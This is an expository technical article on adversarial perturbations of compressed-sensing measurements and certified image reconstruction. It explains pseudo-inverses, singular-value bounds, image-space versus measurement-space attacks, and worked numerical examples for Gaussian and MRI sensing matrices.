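# Adversarial perturbations of compressed-sensing measurements and certified image reconstruction

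## Recovering an image from a few random measurements

Compressed sensing recovers an image, or any other signal, from far fewer measurements than the image has pixels. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (Kutyniok, 2012) dates the field to two 2006 papers, one by David Donoho and one by Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao. Taking fewer measurements shortens magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. A scan that collected every measurement would take several hours, while patients usually spend a few minutes in the scanner, according to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026). In computed tomography (CT), which builds an image from X-ray projections, fewer measurements can mean less radiation for the patient.

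With so few measurements, much of the image has to come from assumptions about what images look like, and a small error in the measurements can cause a large or misleading error in the image. Researchers study adversarial perturbations to find out how large the image error can get in the worst case, and in work on certified reconstruction they try to prove a limit on it.

### The measurement model

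Nearly all of this work starts from one equation:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the image as a list of n pixel values, and y is the measurement vector, the m numbers that the device records. The sensing matrix A has m rows and n columns. Each row holds the weights for one measurement, which is a weighted sum of all the pixels. The last term, e, is the error in the recorded numbers. In compressed sensing, m is smaller than n, often much smaller.

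That leaves fewer equations than unknowns, so even with e = 0 the measurements do not determine the image. For example, an image of two pixels might be measured once with A = [3 4], so that y = 3x₁ + 4x₂. If the true image is (2, 1), the device records y = 10, but (−2, 4), (6, −2) and every other point on the line through them also give 10. Any two of these images differ by a multiple of (4, −3), which A maps to 3·4 − 4·3 = 0. The null space of A is the set of all changes to an image that leave every measurement the same. It has at least n − m dimensions, so an image of 784 pixels with 300 measurements can change in at least 484 independent ways without affecting y.

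Any matrix, including A, has a set of mutually perpendicular directions that stay perpendicular after the matrix acts on them. The matrix stretches each direction by its own factor, called a singular value. For example, the matrix [3 4] stretches the direction (0.6, 0.8) by 5 and the direction (0.8, −0.6) by 0. A matrix is ill-conditioned if its singular values differ widely, which is usually measured by dividing the largest by the smallest. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (Auras, Gandikota and colleagues, 2024) also uses this measure.

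The pseudo-inverse, A†, undoes the stretching where it can and puts zero everywhere else. For [3 4] it multiplies y by (0.12, 0.16), so the measurement 10 becomes the image (1.2, 1.6). This image fits the measurement exactly and has length 2, while the true image has length √5, about 2.24. No image that fits is shorter, as Haltmeier and Hwang (2026) prove in *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems*. Every image that fits is the sum of the pseudo-inverse's answer and a null-space part perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras the null-space part adds its squared length to the total (here 4 + 1 = 5).

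So the pseudo-inverse recovers one part of the image, A†Ax, and loses the rest, here (0.8, −0.6). *GSNR* (Gualdrón-Hurtado, Jacome and colleagues, 2026) calls the lost part invisible to the sensing matrix. It points out that the usual assumptions about images apply to the whole image and leave this part largely unconstrained, which can bias the result.

### What sparsity adds

Sparsity is a better guess about what pictures look like than "the shortest image that fits". A wavelet transform rewrites an image as coarse averages plus local differences at several scales, and for natural images most of the resulting coefficients are close to zero. If only k coefficients matter, and k is well below m, the measurements can determine them even without knowing in advance which k they are.

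Searching for the sparsest image directly means trying combinations of coefficients. Kutyniok notes that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is known. The standard alternative is to minimize the sum of the absolute values (the ℓ1 norm) instead of the number of nonzeros, which gives a convex problem that ordinary solvers can handle. In the two-pixel example, the ℓ1 norm is smallest at (0, 2.5), where it equals 2.5, compared with 2.8 for the pseudo-inverse's answer. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm puts the whole measurement on one pixel, while the pseudo-inverse spreads it over both because it minimizes length. Favoring sparsity helps when the true image is sparse, but the true image here is (2, 1), and the ℓ1 answer is further from it than the pseudo-inverse's.

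Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, took a standard test image, the Logan-Shepp phantom, and kept 512 samples of its Fourier transform along each of 22 radial lines. Setting every unobserved frequency to zero, which gives the minimum-length solution, left severe artefacts all over the image. Choosing instead the image with the least total variation (roughly, the least brightness change between neighbouring pixels) that matched the same samples recovered the original exactly. The phantom consists of flat regions with sharp edges, so this was close to an ideal case. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, proved that when the measurements are noisy, the error for sufficiently sparse signals grows at most in proportion to the noise.

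### Gaussian matrices and real scanners

Theorists who can choose A freely tend to fill it with independent Gaussian random numbers. A random row has no special relation to any pattern of nonzero coefficients, so a sparse image is very unlikely to lie close to the null space. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that a small number of such measurements can recover sparse or nearly sparse images with high accuracy. *Compressed Sensing Using Binary Matrices of Nearly Optimal Dimensions* (2018) describes much of the later research as dividing standard Gaussian entries by √m, which gives them variance 1/m. With that scaling, Ax has on average the same squared length as x, so a measurement error of norm 1 and an image change of norm 1 are comparable in scale. The singular values of such a matrix also stay within a moderate range as long as m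 is well below n.

*Universal and efficient compressed sensing by spread spectrum* (2011) lists the lack of a fast multiplication algorithm, huge memory requirements and difficult hardware implementation as obstacles to using random Gaussian matrices. Measuring an image of 256 by 256 pixels with a quarter as many measurements as pixels requires a matrix of more than a billion entries. Gaussian experiments on robustness therefore tend to be small. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) used one-dimensional signals of 256 values with 100 measurements, and handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels with 300. They call the Gaussian setup both a toy problem and a folkloric benchmark of the field.

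In a scanner, physics determines A. An MRI machine samples the image's spatial frequencies, given by its Fourier transform. Wang (2025), in *User Manual for Model-based Imaging Inverse Problem*, writes this process as a product of three matrices: one for the sensitivity of the receiving coil, one for the Fourier transform, and one that keeps only some of the frequencies. CT samples the Radon transform, whose values are sums of the image along straight lines. The designer of a single-pixel camera, which records a scene through a series of masks, has more freedom to choose A. Results for Gaussian matrices do not automatically apply to MRI or CT, because the null space and singular values differ.

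### Three kinds of reconstruction method

The simplest learned method, a post-processing network, first turns the measurements into a rough image with the pseudo-inverse or a similar operator. It then passes that image through a neural network trained on pairs of rough and true images to remove artefacts and fill in what the first step lost. A common choice is the U-Net, a convolutional network that processes the image at several resolutions. The choice of first step can affect accuracy. In their Gaussian experiments, Genzel and colleagues used a smoothed variant of the pseudo-inverse, and could not train the networks to comparable accuracy when they used the plain transpose Aᵀy as input instead. One drawback of post-processing is that the network's output may no longer agree with the measurements y. Haltmeier and Hwang describe a variant called the null-space network, which can only add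 changes from the null space of A and so preserves the rough image's agreement with y.

Unrolled networks use the measurements repeatedly. They are based on the classical iterative solver, which alternates between two steps. The first step moves the current image x toward agreement with the data by replacing it with x − λAᵀ(Ax − y), where λ is a step size. (In the two-pixel example, one such step from a blank image with λ = 0.04 gives exactly the pseudo-inverse's answer.) The second step cleans up the image, much as a denoiser would. An unrolled network fixes the number of rounds in advance and replaces the clean-up step with a trained network. Genzel and colleagues' version, ItNet, uses a U-Net for this step and also learns the step sizes. An error in y enters an unrolled network again in every round, whereas it enters a post-processing network only once, through the first inversion.

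Total-variation (TV) minimization requires no training. It scores an image by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the signal 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 scores 3, and returns the lowest-scoring image whose measurements lie within a set distance η of y. Researchers use it as the reference method because recovery theorems bound its error for images with few jumps. However, TV has limited expressiveness because it is a convex penalty. Auras and colleagues observe that every convex penalty rates the average of several photographs, which is a blur, as at least as natural as the lowest-rated of those photographs.

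### Perturbations chosen to do damage

An adversarial perturbation is an error chosen to do the most harm. The idea comes from image classification, where an invisible change to a picture of a cat can make a network label it a fire truck. Reconstruction produces an image rather than a label, so the harm is measured by the distance between the reconstructions with and without the perturbation.

The adversary's budget ε limits the Euclidean norm of e, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With 300 measurements and a budget of 1, the adversary may shift every measurement by about 0.058, a single one by 1, or anything in between. Some researchers cap each entry instead; Buğday and colleagues allow at most one millionth per entry. With m measurements, a cap of τ per entry permits a Euclidean norm of up to τ√m, so comparing budgets across the two conventions requires a conversion.

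Random noise can cause much less error than an adversarial perturbation of the same norm. Suppose a method is sensitive to errors in only one direction. Random noise of norm 1 over 300 measurements typically has a component of about 1/√300, or 0.058, along that direction, while an adversary puts the entire perturbation there. Genzel and colleagues measured this gap between random and adversarial noise for both TV minimization and neural networks.

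Researchers also differ on what the adversary maximizes. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, and Genzel and colleagues use the distance between the reconstruction and the true image, whose maximum is the worst-case error. Auras and colleagues use the distance between the reconstructions with and without the perturbation. These distances can differ greatly. In the two-pixel example, the pseudo-inverse has an error of 1 even when y is unperturbed. The worst-case error is at most the error without perturbation plus the largest change in the reconstruction, so a bound on the change alone does not bound the worst-case error.

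Nobody is known to be attacking hospital scanners this way, but there are other reasons to study worst-case errors. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) write that faulty equipment and unavoidable physical noise may together produce errors that are hard to model. Raj and colleagues add calibration errors as another source. If the machine's true matrix is A + B but the software assumes A, the measurements contain an extra term Bx, which depends on the patient and is not random.

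Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, make the bolder claim that damaging perturbations are not rare. Each one is surrounded by a ball of others that also do damage, so random noise has a nonzero probability of hitting one. They drew 100 Gaussian noise vectors, chose by eye the one that most degraded an MRI network's reconstruction, and showed a false dark area in the result. They repeated this with 20 draws and with a single draw. But a nonzero probability can still be tiny. Antun and colleagues allow that large statistical tests might show such artefacts to be infrequent, and the later version of the paper, *The Troublesome Kernel*, adds the condition "if they occur". A simpler argument for limiting the worst case seems stronger, because such a limit covers every error within the budget, whatever its cause, and needs no model of the noise.

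### Attacks and certificates

An attack is a search for a damaging perturbation. The damage it finds is a lower bound on the worst case, because some other perturbation could move the image further. The search seldom finds the true worst case, since the damage has many local maxima, and a weak attack can therefore make a fragile method look robust. Genzel and colleagues restart the search from several random points and keep the worst result.

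A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget moves the output further than a stated distance. This distance is an upper bound on the worst case, and the typical problem is that it may be far too loose to be useful. Suppose the budget in the two-pixel example is 0.5. An attack that tries e = 0.3 moves the pseudo-inverse's image by 0.06. Dividing the budget by the singular value 5 gives a certified limit of 0.5/5 = 0.1, which e = 0.5 reaches, so the certificate is exact here. With a deep network, there is usually a gap between the best attack and the best certificate, and the true worst case lies between the two.

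*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) proves an upper bound on the mean squared error over a population of images. The perturbation budget is also an average, so an adversary may perturb some images more than others. Such a bound can hold even when one patient's scan changes badly, whereas a per-image certificate has to hold for the specific measurement vector being reconstructed.

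## Perturbing the measurements instead of the image

An adversary can perturb either the image x or the measurements y in the equation y = Ax + e. An image-space attack adds r to the image before the device measures it, which changes the measurements by Ar. A measurement-space attack adds e directly to the recorded measurements. The choice determines which perturbations count as small and which reconstruction counts as correct, so testing the same method with perturbations of norm 1 can give very different results for the two attacks.

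### The two objectives

Antun and colleagues work mainly in image space. For a network f, they look for a small r that makes the distance between f(y + Ar) and f(y) large. Raj and colleagues write this search as the maximization of

½‖f(y + Ar) − x‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

where the double bars stand for the Euclidean norm and the true image x takes the place of f(y). This objective has no fixed budget. The weight λ puts a price on the size of r instead. If the method turns r into an error g times as long and makes no other error, the objective equals (g² − λ)‖r‖²/2, so the search favors directions in which the gain g exceeds √λ.

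Raj and colleagues replace this with a search over the measurements themselves:

maximize ‖f(Ax + e) − x‖² over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε

The worst-case error for the image x is the square root of the maximum. A network's robustness score is the average of the maximum over a set of test images.

The two problems are closer than they look. Suppose that every e equals Ar for some r. Of the many r that produce the same e, an attacker who pays for length will choose the shortest, A†e. Substituting it into the first objective gives

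½‖f(y + e) − x‖² − (λ/2)‖A†e‖²

This is a measurement-space attack in which the attacker pays for the length of A†e instead of the length of e.

### Three arguments for measurement space

Raj and colleagues give three reasons to prefer their formulation. The first is that an image-space attack may be unable to produce every measurement error. For any r, Ar lies in the range of A, the set of vectors that A can output. If a device records the same weighted sum of pixels twice, every image gives two equal numbers, so no change to the image can reproduce an error in just one of them. Such errors exist whenever A lacks full row rank, meaning that some of its rows are linear combinations of others.

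The second reason is ill-conditioning, which they illustrate with a matrix of two rows and two columns. In the notation of the published version, A multiplies the first pixel by 1 and the second by a small number a, and the reconstruction f multiplies the measurements by 1 and 1/a, which inverts A exactly. Let a = 0.01 and take the perturbation (0, 0.1):

- Added to the image, it changes the measurements by (0, 0.001). The reconstruction multiplies this by 100 and returns x + (0, 0.1), an error of 0.1.
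- Added to the measurements, it becomes (0, 10) in the reconstruction, an error of 10.

As a shrinks, the second error grows without limit while the first stays at 0.1. An image-space attack on this method finds a gain of exactly 1 in every direction, because A shrinks each perturbation by the same factor by which f enlarges it. Similarly, an image-space attack on the pseudo-inverse of any matrix never finds a gain above 1, because A†A only removes the null-space part of a perturbation r and so cannot make it longer.

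The third reason is that A itself may contain errors. Raj and colleagues point out that an error B in the matrix adds a term Bx to the measurements, and that this term may also lie outside the range of A, in which case an image-space attack cannot produce it.

The second argument depends on the purpose of the test. Antun and colleagues try to separate a network's own faults from the difficulty of the inversion, so they also run each perturbation through an established sparse-recovery method to check that the damage does not come from ill-conditioning. An image-space attack suits that purpose because it cancels the effect of small singular values. But someone who relies on the reconstructed image is exposed to the total error, including the part due to ill-conditioning, and perturbing the measurements is a better test of that total.

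### The arguments applied to a wide Gaussian matrix

The first argument does not apply to the Gaussian matrices of compressed sensing. When m is smaller than n, a Gaussian matrix loses full row rank only if one of its rows lies in the span of the earlier rows, which happens with probability zero. The matrix therefore has full row rank almost surely, so AA† is the identity and every measurement perturbation e equals A(A†e). Antun and colleagues already noted that in many applications a measurement perturbation has a matching image perturbation. For AUTOMAP, one of their six networks, they added the perturbation to the measurements and displayed the matching change in the image.

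With several receiver coils, A can have more rows than columns, in which case it cannot have full row rank. *Instabilities in Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction with Small Adversarial Perturbations*, by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, used knee scans from a 15-channel coil and kept about a quarter of the frequencies, which left nearly four recorded numbers per pixel. Some measurement errors then cannot be produced by any change to the image, but they matter only for some methods. Multiplying by Aᵀ or A† removes the part of e perpendicular to the range of A, so that part cannot affect a method that uses the measurements only through one of these products. It can still affect a network that takes the raw measurements as input.

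For a Gaussian matrix, the second argument becomes a question of exchange rates. The smallest image change that produces e is A†e, and its norm satisfies

‖e‖/σ_max ≤ ‖A†e‖ ≤ ‖e‖/σ_min

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest of the m singular values of A. If they were 4 and 2, for example, a measurement perturbation of norm 1 would correspond to an image change of norm between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on its direction. In the two-by-two example the same perturbation corresponds to anything from 1 to 100.

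The conversion also works for whole budgets. Image changes of norm up to ρ produce an ellipsoid of measurement perturbations that contains every e of norm up to σ_min·ρ and none of norm greater than σ_max·ρ. When error is measured against the true image x in both cases, the worst-case error for an image budget ρ therefore lies between those for measurement budgets σ_min·ρ and σ_max·ρ. A certificate for a measurement budget ε thus also covers every image change of norm up to ε/σ_max.

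The choice of space thus matters more when the ratio σ_max/σ_min is larger. Raj and colleagues measured a ratio of about 2 for their Gaussian matrices, and 8.9 and 7.9 for matrices of the same sizes built from rows of a discrete cosine transform. For Gaussian measurements, the two kinds of attack therefore differ by little more than a rescaling of the budget, and the ill-conditioning argument is weak.

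It has even less for idealized single-coil MRI. In *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022) convert e into the image change A†e and note that the two have equal norms, because the Fourier transform preserves length. All m singular values are 1, so the exchange rate is 1 in every direction. At least one of the MRI experiments of Antun and colleagues used a matrix of this kind, so the first two objections do not affect it. Those objections apply more to their CT experiments, since the Radon transform is less stable to invert.

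When A has full row rank, the third argument's point about the range fails, because Bx equals A(A†Bx). The argument still gives a practical reason to work with measurements, because the size of the error is easy to estimate there. Suppose each entry of a Gaussian matrix has an independent random error whose standard deviation is 1% of the entry's standard deviation. Then ‖Bx‖ is typically about 1% of ‖x‖, or 0.1 for an image of norm 10. Doubling the brightness of the image doubles the error, so a budget stated as a fraction of ‖y‖ suits this kind of fault better than a fixed budget.

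These conversions hold for Euclidean norms. A cap on the largest change to any single pixel behaves differently, as Alaifari and colleagues point out, because adding a null-space component to the image change can lower the largest pixel change without changing e. With the one-row matrix A = [3 4] and e = 1, the pseudo-inverse gives the image change (0.12, 0.16). The change (1/7, 1/7) produces the same e and has a slightly larger Euclidean norm, but its largest entry is about 0.143 instead of 0.16.

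### What the correct reconstruction is

If r is a real change in the image, a faithful method should return x + r. But the image-space objective measures the distance to x, or to the reconstruction of x, so it counts the correct answer as an error of size ‖r‖. The exact inverse in the two-by-two example always correctly returns x + r, yet its score is (1 − λ)‖r‖²/2, which for λ below 1 grows without limit as r grows.

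A network that ignores r and returns x has no error under this objective, but the same behavior could erase a small tumor. Antun and colleagues test for this separately by making r a clearly visible detail, such as a playing-card symbol or a line of text, that the network should preserve. Networks that did very well on one of the two tests tended to do badly on the other. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020) bases its attack on the second test and searches for small synthetic features that a network fails to reconstruct. When r is a real change to the image, the natural error is the distance between f(A(x + r)) and x + r.

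A measurement-space attack leaves the image x unchanged, so the reconstruction is still scored against x. But when A has full row rank, the perturbed measurements y + e are the same as error-free measurements of a different image, x + A†e, so the reconstruction method cannot distinguish the two cases. If A†e looks like a tumor, a method that reconstructs the tumor fits the measurements but has a large error relative to x.

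Alaifari and colleagues therefore display x + A†e next to the reconstruction. An artifact already visible in x + A†e was present in the perturbed measurements, and the method at most amplified it, whereas the method created any artifact that appears only in the reconstruction. However, A†e is only one of many image changes that fit e, and adding a null-space component could change the result of the comparison.

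*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* compares the two standards for whole populations of images. If the adversary may change only the measurements that go with each image, the bound on the damage contains the Lipschitz constant L of the reconstruction method. If the adversary may also change the reference images, √(1 + L²) replaces L. The additional 1 comes from changing the reference image, which changes the error even if the reconstruction stays the same. This difference matters mainly for methods that are already stable, since the factor rises from 1 to 1.41 for L = 1 but by only 0.005 for L = 100.

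### What an attacker needs, and which faults look the same

A measurement-space attacker would have to alter the raw data between the detector and the reconstruction software. Tailoring e to a particular scan also requires reading y first, and the usual searches need a copy of the reconstruction method to compute how its output responds to small changes in y. Maximizing the distance to the true image requires x as well, which a researcher with a test set has but an outsider with access to a scanner's data stream would not. The outsider can use f(y) as the reference instead, as Buğday and colleagues do. They draw a short white line on the unperturbed reconstruction and search for a perturbation that reproduces the line and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

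An image-space attack on a real scanner would require physically changing the patient or object, or knowing A well enough to compute Ar and insert it into the data. Zhang and colleagues consider attacks on the fully sampled image impractical because the attacker does not have that image, and because in a multi-coil scanner even the operator knows A only through estimates of the coils' sensitivities. They also avoid a per-entry cap on changes to the raw data, since it is hard to choose one cap for all entries when the signal is much stronger at low spatial frequencies than at high ones. Instead they perturb the zero-filled image, a rough picture made by multiplying the measurements by the (conjugate) transpose of A.

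With this third option, a change too faint to see in the zero-filled picture Aᵀy can require a large measurement error in the directions where A is weakest. In the two-by-two example, recovering the image from Aᵀy means dividing the second entry by a² = 0.0001, so a perturbation of 0.1 in that entry becomes an error of 1,000. Producing the same perturbation through the measurements would take an e of norm 10. This matters for interpreting Zhang and colleagues' finding that standard linear methods failed under attack at fourfold acceleration but hardly changed at twofold. They attribute the difference to worse conditioning at the higher rate.

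Ordinary faults, such as wrong coil sensitivities and broken detectors, also add an error e to the measurements. Suppose a device takes 300 measurements of similar size, with ‖y‖ = 10. If three channels fail and record zero, e has norm 10·√(3/300) = 1. A bound that holds for every e of norm at most 1 covers this failure, whichever three channels it affects.

Head movement fits a limit on the Euclidean norm less well. If a patient's head turns slightly before the scan, every edge in the image shifts, and the norm of the change can be large even though a radiologist would hardly care. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, therefore treat rotations and measurement noise as separate attacks. A limit high enough to include such rotations would also allow measurement errors far larger than a working scanner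 makes.

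## How the pseudo-inverse carries a perturbation into the image

In a post-processing method, a measurement error e passes through the pseudo-inverse before it reaches the network. This common design appears in a tutorial for Spyrit, a Python toolbox for imaging, and in the experiments on certified reconstruction from Gaussian measurements in *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021). The network's effect on e is hard to predict, but the pseudo-inverse is a matrix, so its worst-case effect can be computed with algebra, without running an attack.

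### The worst direction

Because A† is linear,

A†(y + e) = A†y + A†e

The perturbation e changes the image by A†e, whatever the image was, so an adversary who targets only the pseudo-inverse can use the same e on every scan without reading y first.

The singular value decomposition shows which perturbation is worst. If A has full row rank, there are m perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_m in image space and m perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_m in measurement space such that A turns each vᵢ into σᵢuᵢ. The vᵢ are the right singular vectors, the uᵢ are the left singular vectors, and σᵢ is the singular value that belongs to the pair. The pseudo-inverse goes the other way and turns uᵢ into vᵢ/σᵢ. Now write the perturbation as e = c₁u₁ + … + c_m u_m. Its squared norm is c₁² + … + c_m², and the squared norm of the image change is

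‖A†e‖² = c₁²/σ₁² + … + c_m²/σ_m²

The term with the smallest singular value, σ_min, has the largest weight. An adversary with budget ε therefore moves the image furthest by perturbing the measurements by ε along the matching left singular vector, in either direction. The image then moves by ε/σ_min, so the worst-case gain of the pseudo-inverse is 1/σ_min. The two-pixel matrix [3 4] has a single singular value of 5, so the gain of its pseudo-inverse is 0.2 for every perturbation.

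The error against the true image has a second part, because the pseudo-inverse also loses the null-space part of x. That part is perpendicular to A†e, so the squares add:

worst-case error² = ‖x − A†Ax‖² + ε²/σ_min²

In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.5, the lost part has norm 1 and the perturbation adds at most 0.1. The worst-case error is √1.01, or about 1.005, rather than the 1.1 that comes from adding the two norms.

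### The singular values of a Gaussian matrix

Random matrix theory supplies σ_min for Gaussian matrices. When the entries are standard normal, most singular values lie between √n − √m and √n + √m, according to *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010). For entries of variance 1/m, this range becomes

√(n/m) − 1 to √(n/m) + 1

The smallest and largest singular values also approach the ends of the range as the matrix grows. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) states this for any independent entries with mean zero, equal variance and a finite fourth moment, so the estimate also works for large matrices of random +1s and −1s. If the entries are Gaussian, then at any finite size, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/2), no singular value lies more than t/√m outside the range. With 256 measurements of a 784-pixel image, the range is 0.75 to 2.75. Setting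 t = 3 shows that at least 97.8% of Gaussian matrices of this size have a σ_min above 0.56 and hence a worst gain below 1.8.

Random noise does less damage than the worst perturbation. *Finding structure with randomness* (2009) gives m/(n − m − 1) as the exact expected sum of squared entries in the pseudo-inverse of a standard Gaussian matrix. When the entries of A have variance 1/m, the same number is the mean energy gain, the average of ‖A†e‖²/‖e‖² over random matrices when e is noise with no preferred direction. A formula in *Randomized algorithms for low-rank matrix approximation* (2023) implies the same average for any e fixed independently of A, such as a constant offset in a few detector channels.

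For images of 784 pixels, these formulas give:

| Measurements (m) | Singular values | Worst gain | Mean energy gain, random noise | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 256 | 0.75 to 2.75 | 1.33 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 700 | 0.058 to 2.058 | 17 | 8.4 | 2.9 |

With 100 measurements, the pseudo-inverse shrinks every perturbation. The adversary's advantage over random noise is also small, a factor of about 1.5 at 100 measurements and 1.9 at 256, because the pseudo-inverse of a wide Gaussian matrix is almost equally sensitive in all directions. So if a complete reconstruction method with few Gaussian measurements shows a large gap between adversarial and random noise, most of that gap probably comes from the network.

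For the last row, the finite-size bound does not limit the gain, because with t = 3 the margin of 0.11 is larger than σ_min. A sharper inequality in *Finding structure with randomness* puts the probability that the worst gain exceeds 25 below 1 in 2,000.

### Why the gain explodes as m approaches n

Suppose only the tenth measurement is wrong, by 1. The pseudo-inverse turns this error into the smallest image change that alters the tenth measurement by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. This change must be perpendicular to every other row of A, so only the part of the tenth row that is perpendicular to the other rows contributes to the change in the tenth measurement. If that part has length d, the image change has length 1/d.

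The other m − 1 rows leave n − m + 1 perpendicular dimensions, and the tenth row has an average squared length of 1/m in each, so the squared length of its perpendicular part, d², averages (n − m + 1)/m. For n = 784, d is about 2.6 with 100 measurements, 0.35 with 700 and 0.036 with 784. An error of 1 in the tenth measurement changes the image by 1/d, or about 0.4, 2.9 and 28 respectively. When m is close to n, each new row is almost a linear combination of the earlier ones, and the pseudo-inverse has to magnify the small remaining difference to fit the data exactly. An adversary who spreads the error over all the measurements can cause an even larger image change, up to 1/σ_min.

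For a square matrix, the outcome also depends heavily on the draw. With 784 measurements of 784 pixels, the inequality in *Finding structure with randomness* bounds the chance of a gain above 8,500 at about 10%, which is a weak guarantee. The mean energy gain for a square matrix is infinite because a few draws with σ_min close to zero dominate the average.

Statisticians know the same effect from regression, where each row of the matrix is a data point and each column an unknown coefficient. The pseudo-inverse gives the minimum-norm fit to the data. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proves that, for large matrices, the noise term of this fit is proportional to 1/(γ − 1), where γ = n/m is the number of unknowns per data point. The error therefore peaks when there are as many unknowns as data points and falls again as the ratio grows, a pattern called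 double descent. McKelvey's *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) explains the location of the peak by the behavior of the smallest singular value.

More measurements can therefore make the pseudo-inverse's image worse. For an image of norm 10 with 784 pixels, and random noise whose total norm is 1 regardless of the number of measurements m, the average squared error is the lost part, 100(1 − m/784), plus the noise part, m/(784 − m − 1). The sum is smallest near m = 706, where the typical error is about 4.4. With 776 measurements the typical error is 10.6, which is larger than the error of 10 from a blank image. If an adversary chooses the noise, the best number of measurements drops to about 480, with a worst-case error of 7.2. These optima are for the pseudo-inverse alone, and a network applied after it can shift them.

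### What a given budget means

Multiplying A by a constant c multiplies the measurements and the singular values by c and divides the gain by c, so a perturbation budget is meaningful only relative to the scale of A. For example, with 256 measurements of 784 pixels, increasing the variance of A's normal entries from 1/256 to 1 raises the singular values to between 12 and 44. The worst gain falls from 1.33 to 0.083, although the recovery problem is equally hard.

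Kumar and Goldstein use budgets from 0.2 to 1.0 with 256 measurements, but describe A only as a Gaussian matrix, without specifying its scaling. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, their largest budget could change the pseudo-inverse's image by up to 1.33 under one scaling convention and up to 0.083 under the other. If the digit has norm 10, a budget of 1 is about 10% of ‖y‖ in the first case and 0.6% in the second. Reporting ‖e‖/‖y‖ would remove the ambiguity.

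The ratio σ_max/σ_min does not depend on the scale, and it bounds the relative gain. A 1% error in y changes the pseudo-inverse's image by at most that ratio times 1%. The range above gives a ratio of 3.8/1.8, or 2.1, for the 100-by-784 Gaussian matrices of Raj and colleagues, and 1.8 for the 1,000-by-12,288 matrices they used for small color photographs of faces. Both predictions are close to the measured ratio of about 2.

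Their cosine-transform matrices (ratios 8.9 and 7.9), if scaled to have the same largest singular value as the Gaussian ones, would have worst gains of about 2.3 and 1.8, compared with 0.56 and 0.40 for the Gaussian matrices. This makes them about four times as sensitive, but still far less sensitive than a nearly square Gaussian matrix. When Raj and colleagues wanted a badly conditioned Gaussian matrix for a small test, they had to make one by replacing two of the ten singular values of a 10-by-20 matrix with 0.001 and 0.0001, which gives its pseudo-inverse a worst gain of 10,000.

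### What the pseudo-inverse leaves to the network

A low gain is of little use if the reconstruction loses most of the image. On average, the pseudo-inverse of a Gaussian matrix keeps a fraction m/n of an image's energy (its squared norm). *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* gives a short proof. Rotating image space does not change the distribution of a Gaussian matrix, so the average fraction is the same for every image. The pseudo-inverse keeps m of n perpendicular directions completely and discards the rest, so this average is m/n.

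With 256 measurements, this share is about 33% for an MNIST digit. It is only 8% for a CIFAR-10 image, a color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which consists of 3,072 numbers. The worst gain for the photograph is 0.41. It is this low because the measurements retain so little of the photograph, so it does not show that the CIFAR-10 problem is safer than the MNIST one.

On average, A†Ax contains a copy of x scaled by m/n. The rest is a pattern perpendicular to x that points in a random direction, so the result does not look like a partial image. For a digit of norm 10, the copy has norm 3.3 and the pattern about 4.7. For a photograph of the same norm, the figures are 0.8 and 2.8. The network has to brighten the faint copy while removing the stronger, noise-like pattern.

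The network that follows the pseudo-inverse needs a gain of its own. If two images differ by d, they typically differ by √(m/n)·‖d‖ after the pseudo-inverse, so a network that reconstructs both correctly has to amplify the difference by √(n/m). That factor is 1.75 for the digits and about 3.5 for the photographs. The network needs this gain even without a perturbation, and ordinary training does not prevent it from having a far higher gain in other directions.

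The worst perturbation for A† may not be the worst one for the whole method. Since rotations leave the distribution of A unchanged, the right singular vector for σ_min also points in a random direction and looks like noise. With 256 measurements and a budget of 1, the worst perturbation for A† adds a pattern of norm 1.33 to the digit, or about 0.05 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A network that removes noise-like patterns of norm 4.7 may remove most of this one too. An adversary may do more damage with a perturbation that A† hardly amplifies but that strongly changes the network's output. The total gain still cannot exceed the product of the two stages' worst gains, which would be about 13 with a network gain of 10.

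Genzel and colleagues observed the network's contribution to the artefacts in simulated CT, where the first stage was filtered back-projection, the standard approximate inverse of the Radon transform. A U-Net trained on noiseless data intensified almost invisible distortions that the first stage had left in the image. When they added noise during training, the artefacts that appeared under attack were already present in the first-stage image. The first stage was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the network. Because this experiment used the Radon transform, it does not show how large the effect is for Gaussian measurements.

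### Other linear first stages

The simplest alternative to the pseudo-inverse is the transpose Aᵀ, also called the adjoint. It multiplies the component of y along uᵢ by σᵢ, whereas A† divides it by σᵢ. Its worst gain is σ_max, which stays moderate even when m is close to n. For 700 measurements of 784 pixels, the worst gain is about 2.1, compared with 17 for the pseudo-inverse.

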